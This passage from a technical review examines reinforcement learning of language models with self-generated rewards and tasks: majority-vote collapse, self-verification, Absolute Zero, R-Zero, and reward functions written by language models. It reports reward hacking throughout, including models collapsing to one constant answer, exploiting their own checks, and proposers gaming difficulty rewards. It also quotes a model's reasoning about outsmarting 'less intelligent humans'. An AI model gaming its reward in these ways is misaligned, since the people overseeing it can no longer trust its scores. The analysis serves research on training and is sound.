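The formulas explain the last three failures. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.00003, so the shorter response gets a much higher reward. Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage but rewards repetition. Once a model has repeated a phrase a few times, it can predict the next repetition almost perfectly, so adding more copies raises the average.

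### How repeated voting sharpens a model

A majority-vote reward pushes the model towards whichever answer it already gives most often. He and colleagues call this sharpening and derive it from the standard objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model. For a fixed reward, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

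where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Take the current model as the reference, and let $p$ be the probability that it gives the majority answer. Attempts with that answer have a reward of 1, so their probability is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. All other attempts are multiplied by $e^0 = 1$. The new probability of the majority answer is therefore

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

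Dividing by $1 - p'$ gives a simpler form:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same number, which is 2.72 when $\beta = 1$. If the majority answer starts with a probability of 40%, one update raises its odds from 0.67 to 1.81, a probability of 64%. If each updated model becomes the reference for the next update, the probability rises to 83% after the second update and 93% after the third.

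This calculation does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct. If it is wrong and the right answer starts at 30%, the same three updates reduce the right answer's probability to 18%, 8% and then 3%. In the limit, the model gives only the majority answer, though the solutions that lead to that answer keep the same relative frequencies.

The calculation assumes that the reference is updated along with the model. If the reference stayed fixed at its starting point and the majority answer didn't change, the best policy would remain at 64%.

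He and colleagues state a theorem that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1. In the main text, they assume only that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises with every update. These assumptions don't guarantee convergence to 1. For example, the probability could go from 40% to 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%, with each increase half the previous one, and keep rising forever without reaching 60%.

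The proof in their appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the ideal policy. That is enough. Late in training, the probability of all other answers shrinks with each update to at most

$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$$

times its previous value. With $\beta = 1$ and updates that cover 1% of the distance, it falls by about 0.6% per update and takes some 360 updates to fall tenfold. The faster rate in the main text, $e^{-1/\beta}$, applies only if every update goes all the way.

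To test the assumptions, the researchers trained on four MATH-500 problems one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to over 98% within 50 updates. However, most of their other experiments used only eight attempts per problem. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a vote among eight attempts picks the less likely one about 29% of the time, with ties broken at random. The majority answer is therefore much less certain to stay the same in ordinary training.

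The formula also predicts the speed of sharpening poorly. He and colleagues used no divergence penalty by default. When they added one with $\beta = 0.005$, the formula implied that a single update would multiply the odds by $e^{200}$, enough to complete the sharpening. Collapse actually took many updates, only about 40 more than without the penalty. The size of the training steps evidently mattered more than $\beta$.

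The researchers only sketch a proof for most confidence rewards, and they acknowledge that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. Their claim that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the model therefore rests largely on experiments.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with a majority-vote reward. On three mathematics competitions, the model at first matched or exceeded a copy trained on true answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Shafayat et al. saw the same pattern on DAPO. Their larger model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward and the divergence from the original model jumped.

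After the collapse, that model produced an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal for the reward, since a model that answers every question with the same number always agrees with itself. Under GRPO, the model would also keep this policy, because the rewards produce no update when all the answers in a group agree.

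He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of attempts, the divergence penalty and the number of updates per batch. Some of these settings, including the number of attempts, mattered a lot. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. More attempts make the vote more reliable, but they also sharpen the model faster. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes.

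Stopping training early preserves the gains, but developers can't use the reward to decide when to stop because it keeps rising. Shafayat and colleagues suggest tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, so developers would still need some reference answers, though far fewer.

The starting model also matters. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. A version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with checked answers, did not collapse during the run. More than 80% of its rewards continued to match those based on the true answers.

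Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR. He et al. propose using the time to collapse to choose which model to train, since measuring it took less than a fifth of the tokens that RLVR did. This test requires reference answers, despite their claim that it doesn't, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones.

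The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using average log-probability as the reward. They then checked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always chooses the most likely next token. In 22 cases, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident in it. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. This is close to what the sharpening calculation predicts for a problem in isolation.

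### Why wrong votes can still teach something

Sharpening a model on problems it gets wrong can still improve its answers to other problems. He et al. chose six problems on which the model's most confident attempt was usually wrong and trained a separate copy on each. The model grew more confident in its mistakes, but its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. They also trained a model on 32 problems selected so that almost every majority answer was wrong, and its accuracy in two competitions still improved.

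Wilson and colleagues argue that the single-problem calculation misses how training works in practice, where each update combines the attempts at many problems and changes parameters that all of them share. In their measurements, with batches of 64 to 128 problems, the attempts at a given problem accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label on one problem therefore does little harm unless mistakes on many problems push the model in the same direction.

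In Gupta and Joshi's simplest case, the errors are random. If each correct reward has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, then their $J$, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers, is $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The expected update shrinks by the same factor, so flipping 30% of the rewards makes it 40% as large without changing its direction. Random errors also matter less in larger batches. With four times as many problems, the sum of the independent errors only doubles, while the shared signal quadruples.

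To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses. They compared the direction of each update with that of the update from a reward based on the true answers. On their scale, 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means the updates point away from each other. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

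| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| True answers, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, 20% flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote won by the answer with the most self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty of each response | – | 0.90 |
| Length of each response | – | −0.42 |

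The two sets of flipped rewards contain the same number of errors. When the errors depend on length, they all push the model in the same wrong direction, so they don't cancel. Rewarding self-certainty also favours one kind of response on every problem. Majority-vote errors mostly differ from problem to problem, and the estimated agreement was about 1 on all five Qwen and Llama models tested.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote for 20 steps. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, which weren't in the training set. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change. This contradicts the strict view that voting can only reinforce answers the model already prefers.

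Training on true answers still improved the model more than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of single attempts by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for training on votes. The gap was larger for the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts, which rose by 9.9 points with true answers and 2.6 with votes. Training on votes mostly taught the model to reach in one attempt an answer that it could already have found by taking a vote.

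These findings are compatible with the later collapse, because updates that each point in nearly the right direction can still share a small error that grows over many steps. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000. In the nine steps over which Wilson and colleagues tracked errors, the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than independent errors would.

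### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

When He and colleagues used majority votes as the reward, more training data made models less robust, which is the opposite of its usual effect. They trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did.

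With 32 problems, the model trains on each one 600 times, and its answers to each problem soon agree, leaving little to reward. He and colleagues suggest that it memorises those answers without changing much elsewhere. The 512-problem run moved about twice as far from the original model as the 32-problem run did. The safest use may therefore be to train briefly on the test problems themselves, as TTRL's name (test-time reinforcement learning) implies. When the researchers trained on the 40 problems of one competition, accuracy rose and levelled off, and it also improved on a second competition.

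Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size as a race. In a simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and the preference on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The sign of $z_i$ determines which of the two answers the model favours. The number $u_i$ is specific to problem $i$, $v$ is shared by all problems, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $v$. In a language model, $v$ might represent a general preference for short answers or for a particular number.

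With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training, but every problem updates $v$. Doubling the number of problems therefore doubles the time the model takes to settle on an answer to each one, while a shared bias still grows at the same rate. If the bias becomes large enough before the model settles on separate answers, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

For votes among three attempts, the average pull on a problem that favours its answer with probability $p$ is

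$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The pull is greatest, at 0.096, when $p$ is 79%. Until then, a small shared bias grows, and beyond that it shrinks. Ding derives a critical number of problems, which in simulations is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln[0.096 / F(p)]}$$

If the model starts at 62% on each problem, $F(p)$ is 0.058 and the logarithm is about 0.51. With $\lambda = 0.1$, collapse should become likely at around 500 problems; in simulations, the threshold was 536. Halving $\lambda$ would quadruple the predicted number. In simulated runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance, while the reward rose to 0.999.

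Ding also trained a small Transformer to decide which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. One version, in which no parameter change could push all the answers the same way, never collapsed. Adding a shared bias to it caused collapses, which became more frequent as the bias grew stronger. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the failure.

It is less clear how well the theory predicts when a real model will fail. Predictions based on the network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Adding a reward for balanced answers stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but the network then learned another rule unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test pretrained language models, in which different problems share parameters in much more complicated ways.

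Both October 2026 papers attribute the danger to what problems have in common. This suggests that developers could train on varied problems and look for mistakes that recur across them. Nobody has yet shown that the small shared error Wilson and colleagues measured grows into the collapse He and colleagues saw.

### Gains from random rewards

It is hard to know how much of the early improvement comes from the intrinsic reward. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some models, including Qwen models, improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. Ding notes that even random rewards can help.

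A random reward contains no information about which attempts are better. If a coin toss decides each reward, every attempt has the same expected reward and an expected advantage of zero. Individual updates still move the model, but in no consistent direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on their five models, where random rewards produced updates unrelated to the correct direction at every batch size. If a model improves when trained on random rewards, the improvement must therefore come from something else in training or from how researchers measure it.

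One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's pretraining text included the test problems and their solutions. Reinforcement learning could then make the model recall those solutions more reliably without improving its reasoning. Mingqi Wu and colleagues raised this concern about reinforcement learning results in 2025. Researchers have also examined clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one batch can change the probability of each token. Because the limit doesn't affect all tokens equally, it could give training a direction even when the rewards cancel out. Wilson and colleagues' measurements cannot test this because they compare updates at a point where clipping has no effect.

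The early gains from intrinsic rewards may also come from learning the correct output format, an explanation that He and colleagues attribute to Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues. When the reward is based on majority votes, an attempt that doesn't put its answer where the program looks for it cannot match the most common answer, so training discourages it. Learning the format can quickly raise a test score without making the model better at mathematics.

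These explanations matter because Shafayat and colleagues used a Qwen model in all their experiments, and Wilson and colleagues trained only a Qwen model. Wilson and colleagues checked for overlap between their training and test problems and found that removing three similar ones made little difference, but that check doesn't cover the pretraining text. A fair test of majority voting would use problems written after the pretraining data was collected and include a copy of the model trained on random rewards.

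### When the model checks its own answers

He et al. conclude that developers should look for external rewards, which depend on something other than the model's own confidence. They tested one example, self-verification, on Countdown. The model writes an arithmetic expression and then, in response to a second prompt, judges whether it solves the puzzle. One version of that prompt includes instructions to check that the expression is valid arithmetic and uses each given number once and no other numbers.

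The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Both models solved more new puzzles after training with self-verification as the reward than with average log-probability. The self-verification rewards became less accurate around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own checks, but their accuracy then recovered. The rewards remained correct more than half the time, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising.

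The checks depended heavily on the model's ability to follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

The paper is not entirely clear about what supplied the reward. It mentions a ground-truth scoring function, a program that evaluates the expression, in connection with computing rewards. But it also plots a separate "Self-Verify Reward" and describes this as the reward used in training. The most natural reading is that the model was trained on its own verdicts, and the program was used to measure whether they were right. If the program's result had been part of the reward, this would have been ordinary RLVR.

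On that reading, calling the reward external is misleading. He et al. argue that external checks stay reliable as a model improves. That is true of a program that computes 39 + 13, but a model that judges its own work isn't guaranteed to stay reliable, because training changes the judge along with the answers. They also cite DeepSeekMath-V2 in support, but DeepSeek trained its verifier on proofs graded by experts.

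Voting always rewards a model that gives the same answer to every puzzle, but with self-verification, the model will reject that answer on almost all of them if it checks the numbers properly. It can do this because people wrote the rules of Countdown into the prompt, which gives it something to check besides its own agreement. Those rules take only a few lines to state and apply. Checking a long proof is much harder, and a model that misses a flaw while writing the proof may miss it again when grading it.

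## Can a model write its own tasks and its own reward function?

When He and colleagues had models check their own Countdown answers, people still supplied the puzzles and the rules. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 have the model write the problems as well. Researchers usually train a proposer to write problems and a solver to attempt them, both with reinforcement learning. Other systems have a language model write the reward function itself as code.

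### One model that sets and solves problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave both roles to a single language model. Each problem consists of a short Python program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. The proposer writes the program and the input, and a code executor runs the program to get the output, so the proposer can set a problem without knowing the answer.

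Take a program that adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 4 + 16 = 20. The system hides one part and asks the solver to supply it:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 20.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any input that produces 20 counts, so [4, 2] is as good as the original list.
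- In induction, it sees a description and several inputs with their outputs, and writes a program that produces them. The executor also tests this program on inputs that the solver hasn't seen.

In each round, the proposer receives some earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. The executor runs the new programs, and the system rejects any that crash, use banned software packages or give different outputs on two runs. The proposer loses a point for each rejection. The system adds valid problems to a store. The solver then attempts the problems, the executor checks its answers, and training updates the model for both roles. The training algorithm resembles GRPO, but it compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of problem.

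Training began with one hand-written example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues note that the base model could have started without it.

### What makes a good problem

A correct answer earns the solver a reward of 1. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

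Here $\bar{r}$ is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem the solver gets right once and 0.5 for one it gets right four times. The reward is 0 for a problem it always or never solves.

Zhao and colleagues say that this favours moderate difficulty, but among problems with at least one success, the hardest one earns the most. Chance moderates this, because all the attempts at a very hard problem will usually fail. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$, then over $n$ attempts the proposer earns on average

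$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts per problem, the expected reward for writing a problem is highest, at 0.65, when the solver succeeds 26% of the time. With 16 attempts, it is highest when the solver succeeds 17% of the time. The number of attempts therefore determines how hard the problems should be.

The formula is meant to estimate how much the solver would learn from a problem, but it measures only difficulty. Tracing a program with forty arbitrary additions might be hard enough to earn a good reward but teach the solver little.

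The researchers also tried rewarding programs for being complicated and for differing from earlier ones, without much benefit. In another experiment, they required new programs to build on old ones. The model often wrote a program that only returned the old program's result, which met the requirement without making the problem harder.

### Results without collected problems

*Absolute Zero* reports that its best model with seven billion parameters averaged 50.4 on tests of coding and mathematics. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size trained on problems that people had collected. But the two models had different starting points. A comparison between models with the same starting point is less clear-cut:

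| Starting model | Before training | After *Absolute Zero* | Best rival trained on collected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Matching such rivals without any collected problems is still impressive. The coding model's average math score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it trained only on programs. Larger coding models also gained more, improving by 5.7 points at three billion parameters, 10.2 at seven billion and 13.2 at fourteen billion.

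The largest gains all came from Qwen models, some of which improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, and the main comparisons don't test for this.

Training the proposer accounted for only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the model for problems, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 45.4, which kept 5.6 of the 7.0 points it gained from the full method. The score fell further, to 43.8, when they removed the induction problems or stopped showing the proposer earlier examples. The model could evidently write useful problems before it received any reward for doing so.

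Zhao and colleagues caution that such a system still needs oversight, but they did not study how to manage one safely. In one piece of reasoning, the Llama version described an aim to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans".

### When no executor supplies the answer

A code executor can't answer a word problem, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) trains the solver on majority votes among its own answers. The proposer, called the challenger, gets the highest reward for problems on which the solver is about 50% sure of its answer. This target suits GRPO because the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. It is highest when $p$ is 0.5, so the rewards differ most between attempts and are rarely all the same.

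The target also rewards the challenger for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and votes are less reliable on those questions than on easy ones. *Absolute Zero* avoids this problem because the executor's output doesn't depend on how often the solver's answers agree. Training on votes can also end in the collapse described earlier.

*R-Zero* reports that after three rounds, the average score on general reasoning tests rose by 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and by 3.65 for the smaller OctoThinker-3B.

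*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses both approaches. The system starts from a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. In arithmetic and algebra, the solver makes four attempts at each problem and learns from a majority vote. The proposer earns a reward of 1 unless all four answers agree, which suggests the problem is too easy, or all four differ, which suggests it is too hard.

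One published sample shows the weakness of this method. The proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235. If most of the solver's attempts had contained the same mistake, training would have rewarded it.

For programming, the proposer writes five tests along with each problem, and the solver's reward is the share of tests that its program passes. The proposer earns 1 if the program passes some of the tests but not all. It could therefore earn 1 by setting a trivial problem with one wrong test, because a correct program would pass only the other four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no safeguard to ensure that the questions are reasonable.

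They also trained a version that rewarded only the format of the answer, which shows how much of the improvement came from learning where to put it:

| Test | Before training | Format reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0% | – | 39.1% |

Most of the gain in multiplication seems to be real, but for linear equations, the format reward alone produced 11.3 of the 16 points gained. All the scores after training are slightly inflated, because each is the best test result during 100 steps of training, averaged over three runs.

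As in *Absolute Zero*, much of the improvement did not require training the proposer. With a fixed proposer, the solver still reached 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on linear equations. But writing problems during training did help. When the researchers generated 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, the problems were less varied and the model learned less, even though the prompt asked for a wide range of difficulty.

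### What people still supplied

"Zero data" describes the training problems, not everything that went into these systems. People made different contributions to each one:

| | *Absolute Zero* | *R-Zero* | *Self-Questioning Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained Qwen and Llama models | Pretrained models, including Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen and Llama models already trained to follow instructions |
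| Source of answers | Python and its executor | A voting rule | A voting rule, or tests written by the proposer |
| Proposer's reward | Higher for harder problems that the solver sometimes solves | Highest when the solver is about 50% sure | 1 for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard |
| Other human choices | Three problem types, prompts, banned packages, one example program | Division into challenger and solver | Topic, prompts, output format |

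The prompts took more work than the phrase "a single prompt" suggests. For algebra, Chen and colleagues asked the model for three varied problems with whole-number coefficients and told it to select the last one. For programming, they specified the input type, difficulty and test layout. They had to revise the prompts to get usable output, and they acknowledge that this leaves some hand-engineering in the system. They suggest a future system might learn to improve its own prompts.

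The largest human contribution is the starting model, because people wrote much of the text from which it learned what a programming exercise or an algebra problem looks like.

### Models that build more of the environment

Later systems divide the work among more roles. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions about pictures without the collection of images this would normally require. A proposer describes a visual idea and writes questions about it, a coder writes a program that draws the picture, and a solver answers the questions. Running the program produces an exact image but doesn't guarantee that the question suits it.

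*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the method to agents that use a search tool. Its proposer writes questions with checkable answers and uses the solver's results to make the questions harder. The paper reports that its agents match or beat strong ones trained on collected questions and answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver. *LongZero* (2026) notes that others have extended the idea to games.

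These systems automate the kind of work DeepSeek's agents do when they build programming tasks, but they aim to start without collected examples. A judge that learns alongside the other roles could also do some of the checking. It would need its own reward, so someone or something would have to decide what counts as good judging.

### Writing the reward as code

In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, an early system for writing reward functions with a language model. *READY* (2026) describes Eureka as an evolutionary search in which the model repeatedly improves reward code using feedback from the environment. This feedback comes from agents trained with reinforcement learning on the model's reward functions.

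Suppose a language model is writing a reward function to make a simulated robot walk. Its first version might reward forward speed, and the robot might learn to dive forward and fall. The model could then add a reward for staying upright. If the robot then learned to stand still, the model could adjust the balance between the two rewards. An engineer would go through much the same steps by hand.

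*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards often matched those designed by experts. It adds that the strongest evidence for such methods still comes from robotics and control.

In these systems, people still state what they want. *ERFSL* (2026), for example, turns a user's requirements into numerical objectives, such as zero violations of a constraint, and has a language model write a piece of reward code for each one. The model then proposes five sets of weights for combining the pieces and adjusts them based on the training results.

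### A search for rewards in mathematics

Ahmadi and colleagues applied the same idea to training a language model. They used Kimi K2, a large language model, to write reward functions for a much smaller one, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The small model learned to solve GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In each of five rounds, Kimi K2 wrote ten reward functions, and a program checked that the code was safe and ran properly. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the small model for 500 steps with each function, ranked the results and included the ranking in Kimi K2's next prompt.

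People wrote three fixed rewards that applied in every run, so Kimi K2 never had to define a correct answer. Two rewarded the right format, and the third compared the answer with a reference answer. The system rejected any code that would have replaced them. The table shows the results of adding some of Kimi K2's rewards to the fixed ones.

| Added reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
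| Up to 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning | 64.9% |
| Five good rewards, one from each round | 66.0% |
| 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, otherwise −1 | 9.4% |
| −1 if the correct answer appears in the reasoning, otherwise +1 | 5.5% |
| 5 points for a correct answer after at most 30 words of reasoning, fewer after longer reasoning | 3.0% |

The best single reward counts lines and doesn't check the answer. It could help because a fixed reward already checked correctness. The bad rewards also sound reasonable. The penalty for mentioning the answer was meant to stop the model from copying it into the reasoning, but the model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then guess. The bonus for short reasoning led the model to cut its reasoning to almost nothing before it had learned to solve the problems.

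Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the rewards by F1, which they say balances correct answers against proper format. Under their definitions, F1 equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is accuracy, so it ranks the rewards the same way accuracy does. The average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last, with a dip in the third. Training with the fixed rewards alone gave 0.609. On average, adding a first-round reward was therefore slightly worse than adding none, and the search succeeded because the researchers could use training runs to identify the few good ones.

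The researchers chose the rewards using the same 1,319 test questions they report results on. This makes the best scores somewhat too high, but it can't explain a gain of 22 points, since the sampling error for one score is only about 1.3 points.

Formatting could explain more of it. The main accuracy figures count an answer as wrong if it is not in the required place. With more lenient marking, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 67.7% for a combination of the top three rewards, but only from 66.0% to 67.3% for the best combination. The lenient comparison leaves out the model trained on the fixed rewards alone, so some of that model's apparent weakness in mathematics may be a failure to follow the format.

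As a control, the researchers added five randomly chosen rewards, and accuracy fell to 2.4%. They conclude that the feedback between rounds produced the gain. But their random choice included the worst reward, and more than a quarter of random choices of five would include at least one of the three disastrous rewards. The control shows that selection matters, but to test the feedback, they would have to compare the five rounds with 50 rewards written all at once and ranked in the same way.

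### Training the model that proposes rewards

Kimi K2 saw the results of earlier rounds, but its parameters did not change. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, also trained the model that proposes the rewards. Their system, DERL, has two loops. In the inner loop, a language model trains on a proposed reward. In the outer loop, a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learns to propose better rewards. The outer loop maximises

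$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \pi_\psi}\big[\text{Perf}(\theta^*(\phi))\big]$$

Here $\pi_\psi$ is the model that proposes rewards, $\phi$ is a proposed reward, $\theta^*(\phi)$ is the language model after training on it, and Perf is the trained model's success rate on held-out tasks. GRPO trains both models, treating the proposed rewards as a group of attempts.

The proposer doesn't write free-form code. It combines a few measurements that people have defined, using weights and arithmetic. For agents, the first measurement, $g_1$, is 1 if the agent completes the task. The others, $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$, are average scores for the steps at the beginning, middle and end. One possible reward is

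$$g_1 + g_2 \cdot \frac{g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}$$

If an agent completes the task and scores 0.5, 1 and 0 in the three parts, its reward is 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions and chooses actions. They trained agents on four kinds of task and tested them on two others. Agents rewarded only for finishing the task succeeded 29.7% of the time. The strongest published method, which uses a hand-designed reward, reached 56.3%. Agents trained with DERL's reward reached 65.0%, and those trained with a version that changed the reward during training reached 76.4%.

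The benefit was much smaller in mathematics, where checking the final answer already works well. On the MATH test, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 60.5%, or to 60.9% with a changing reward. Averaging all the measurements lowered it to 54.9%, because this rewarded formatting over reasoning.

Training the proposer helped. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, its final reward gave 79.2% accuracy. Rewards from GPT-4o, which saw earlier results but was not trained on them, gave 77.2%, random search gave 76.5%, and checking only the answer gave 75.8%. But finding one reward takes 64 training runs, with eight proposals at each of eight steps.

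In another test, the researchers deliberately reversed one measurement so that it penalised correct formatting. The proposer learned to give it a negative weight, which turned the penalty back into a reward. The proposer could correct this human error because the success rate in the outer loop was still correct.

### The regress

DERL can discover a reward function only because it already has a way to compare the models that the rewards produce. The same is true of any method that chooses between rewards. Let $\pi_R$ be the model that results from training on reward $R$. Choosing the best reward means finding

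$$R^* = \arg\max_R M(\pi_R)$$

where $M$ measures how good the resulting model is. $M$ turns a model's behaviour into a number, so for the system that proposes rewards, $M$ is itself a reward function. A model could propose $M$ too, but choosing between two versions of $M$ would require another measure, and so on. This is the regress argument.

Scoring each model with the reward function it was trained on doesn't solve the problem, because a function that gives every output the highest possible score would always win. Majority-vote rewards can collapse for a similar reason.

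A model could instead use its present standards to choose its next reward. This is coherent, and it might produce a much better reward, just as DERL found a more useful one than success alone. But the present standards then serve as $M$, and they came from earlier training. If every measure had to be tested against another, the system would never reach a choice, so in practice it has to accept some measure without such a test.

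In DERL, that measure is a match with a reference answer or a report from the environment that the task is complete. In the search by Ahmadi and colleagues, it is accuracy on GSM8K. *Absolute Zero* has a less obvious one, which is performance on tests that people had written. Its model trained without collected problems, but Zhao and colleagues carried out the outer loop themselves by comparing versions of the method on those tests, which helped them decide which version to keep.

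The distinction between a reward and the purpose it serves is older than these systems. Cheng and colleagues trace the practice of optimising a reward for its designer's objective to a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto, *Where do rewards come from?* A reward can look quite different from that objective. Kimi K2's most useful single addition to the reward was a count of the lines of reasoning, although such a count doesn't measure mathematical ability.

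The regress argument shows only that a system can't choose all its standards using standards it has also chosen. It doesn't show that people must write detailed rewards or that the final measure must be complicated. In ALFWorld, a simple record of success or failure was enough to find a reward that guided the agent through each part of a task. Because the system's other standards depend on the final measure, an error in it is especially serious. DERL could correct a reversed formatting score, but if the environment had reported failures as successes, the outer loop would have trained the proposer to produce more failures.

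### Could evolution or the environment supply the measure?

Animals seem to offer a counterexample. Nobody designed their pleasures and pains, yet these guide learning well enough for animals to survive. Natural selection can end the regress because it doesn't need to evaluate anything. Animals with useful drives leave more descendants, so those drives become more common.

This shows that a final measure can exist without a designer, but not that people would want that measure. Natural selection favours reproduction, and so it sometimes rewards accurate beliefs and sometimes rewards deception. If language models competed to be copied, selection would favour whatever got them copied. People could make copying depend on correct proofs or helpful answers, but then they would be supplying the measure again.

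Evolutionary search in software usually relies on a score, and researchers decide what that score measures. READY, for example, keeps a separate population of reward functions for each task and uses such a score to identify weak ones and replace them with better ones.

The environment is a more promising source of reference answers. When Python runs a program and returns 20, that result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the model can't change it by sounding confident. A code executor can therefore provide reference answers for problems no person has seen. If the model also writes the problems, it and the executor together supply the tasks, the reference answers and much of the checking.

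People still choose what to reward. Python determines what a program returns, but Zhao and colleagues decided that predicting its output was worth learning, and that problems the solver sometimes fails should be rewarded. ALFWorld also depends on human choices, since the environment can report when a task is complete only because its developers defined completion for each task.

The physical world contains no such definitions. If an engineer wrongly predicts that a bridge will carry its load, the bridge collapses. A system that tested its designs in the real world could learn a great deal from such failures without anyone grading its work. But the collapse shows only that the design was too weak for the load. It doesn't determine how much more to spend on a safer bridge, or whether the town needed a bridge there.

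## Is it right to call this training self-supervised?

Many researchers call training without reference answers self-supervised. The term comes from an older branch of machine learning, where it describes the source of a model's targets, which are the outputs that training pushes the model towards. By that standard, the term fits some of these methods well and others badly.

### Four kinds of learning

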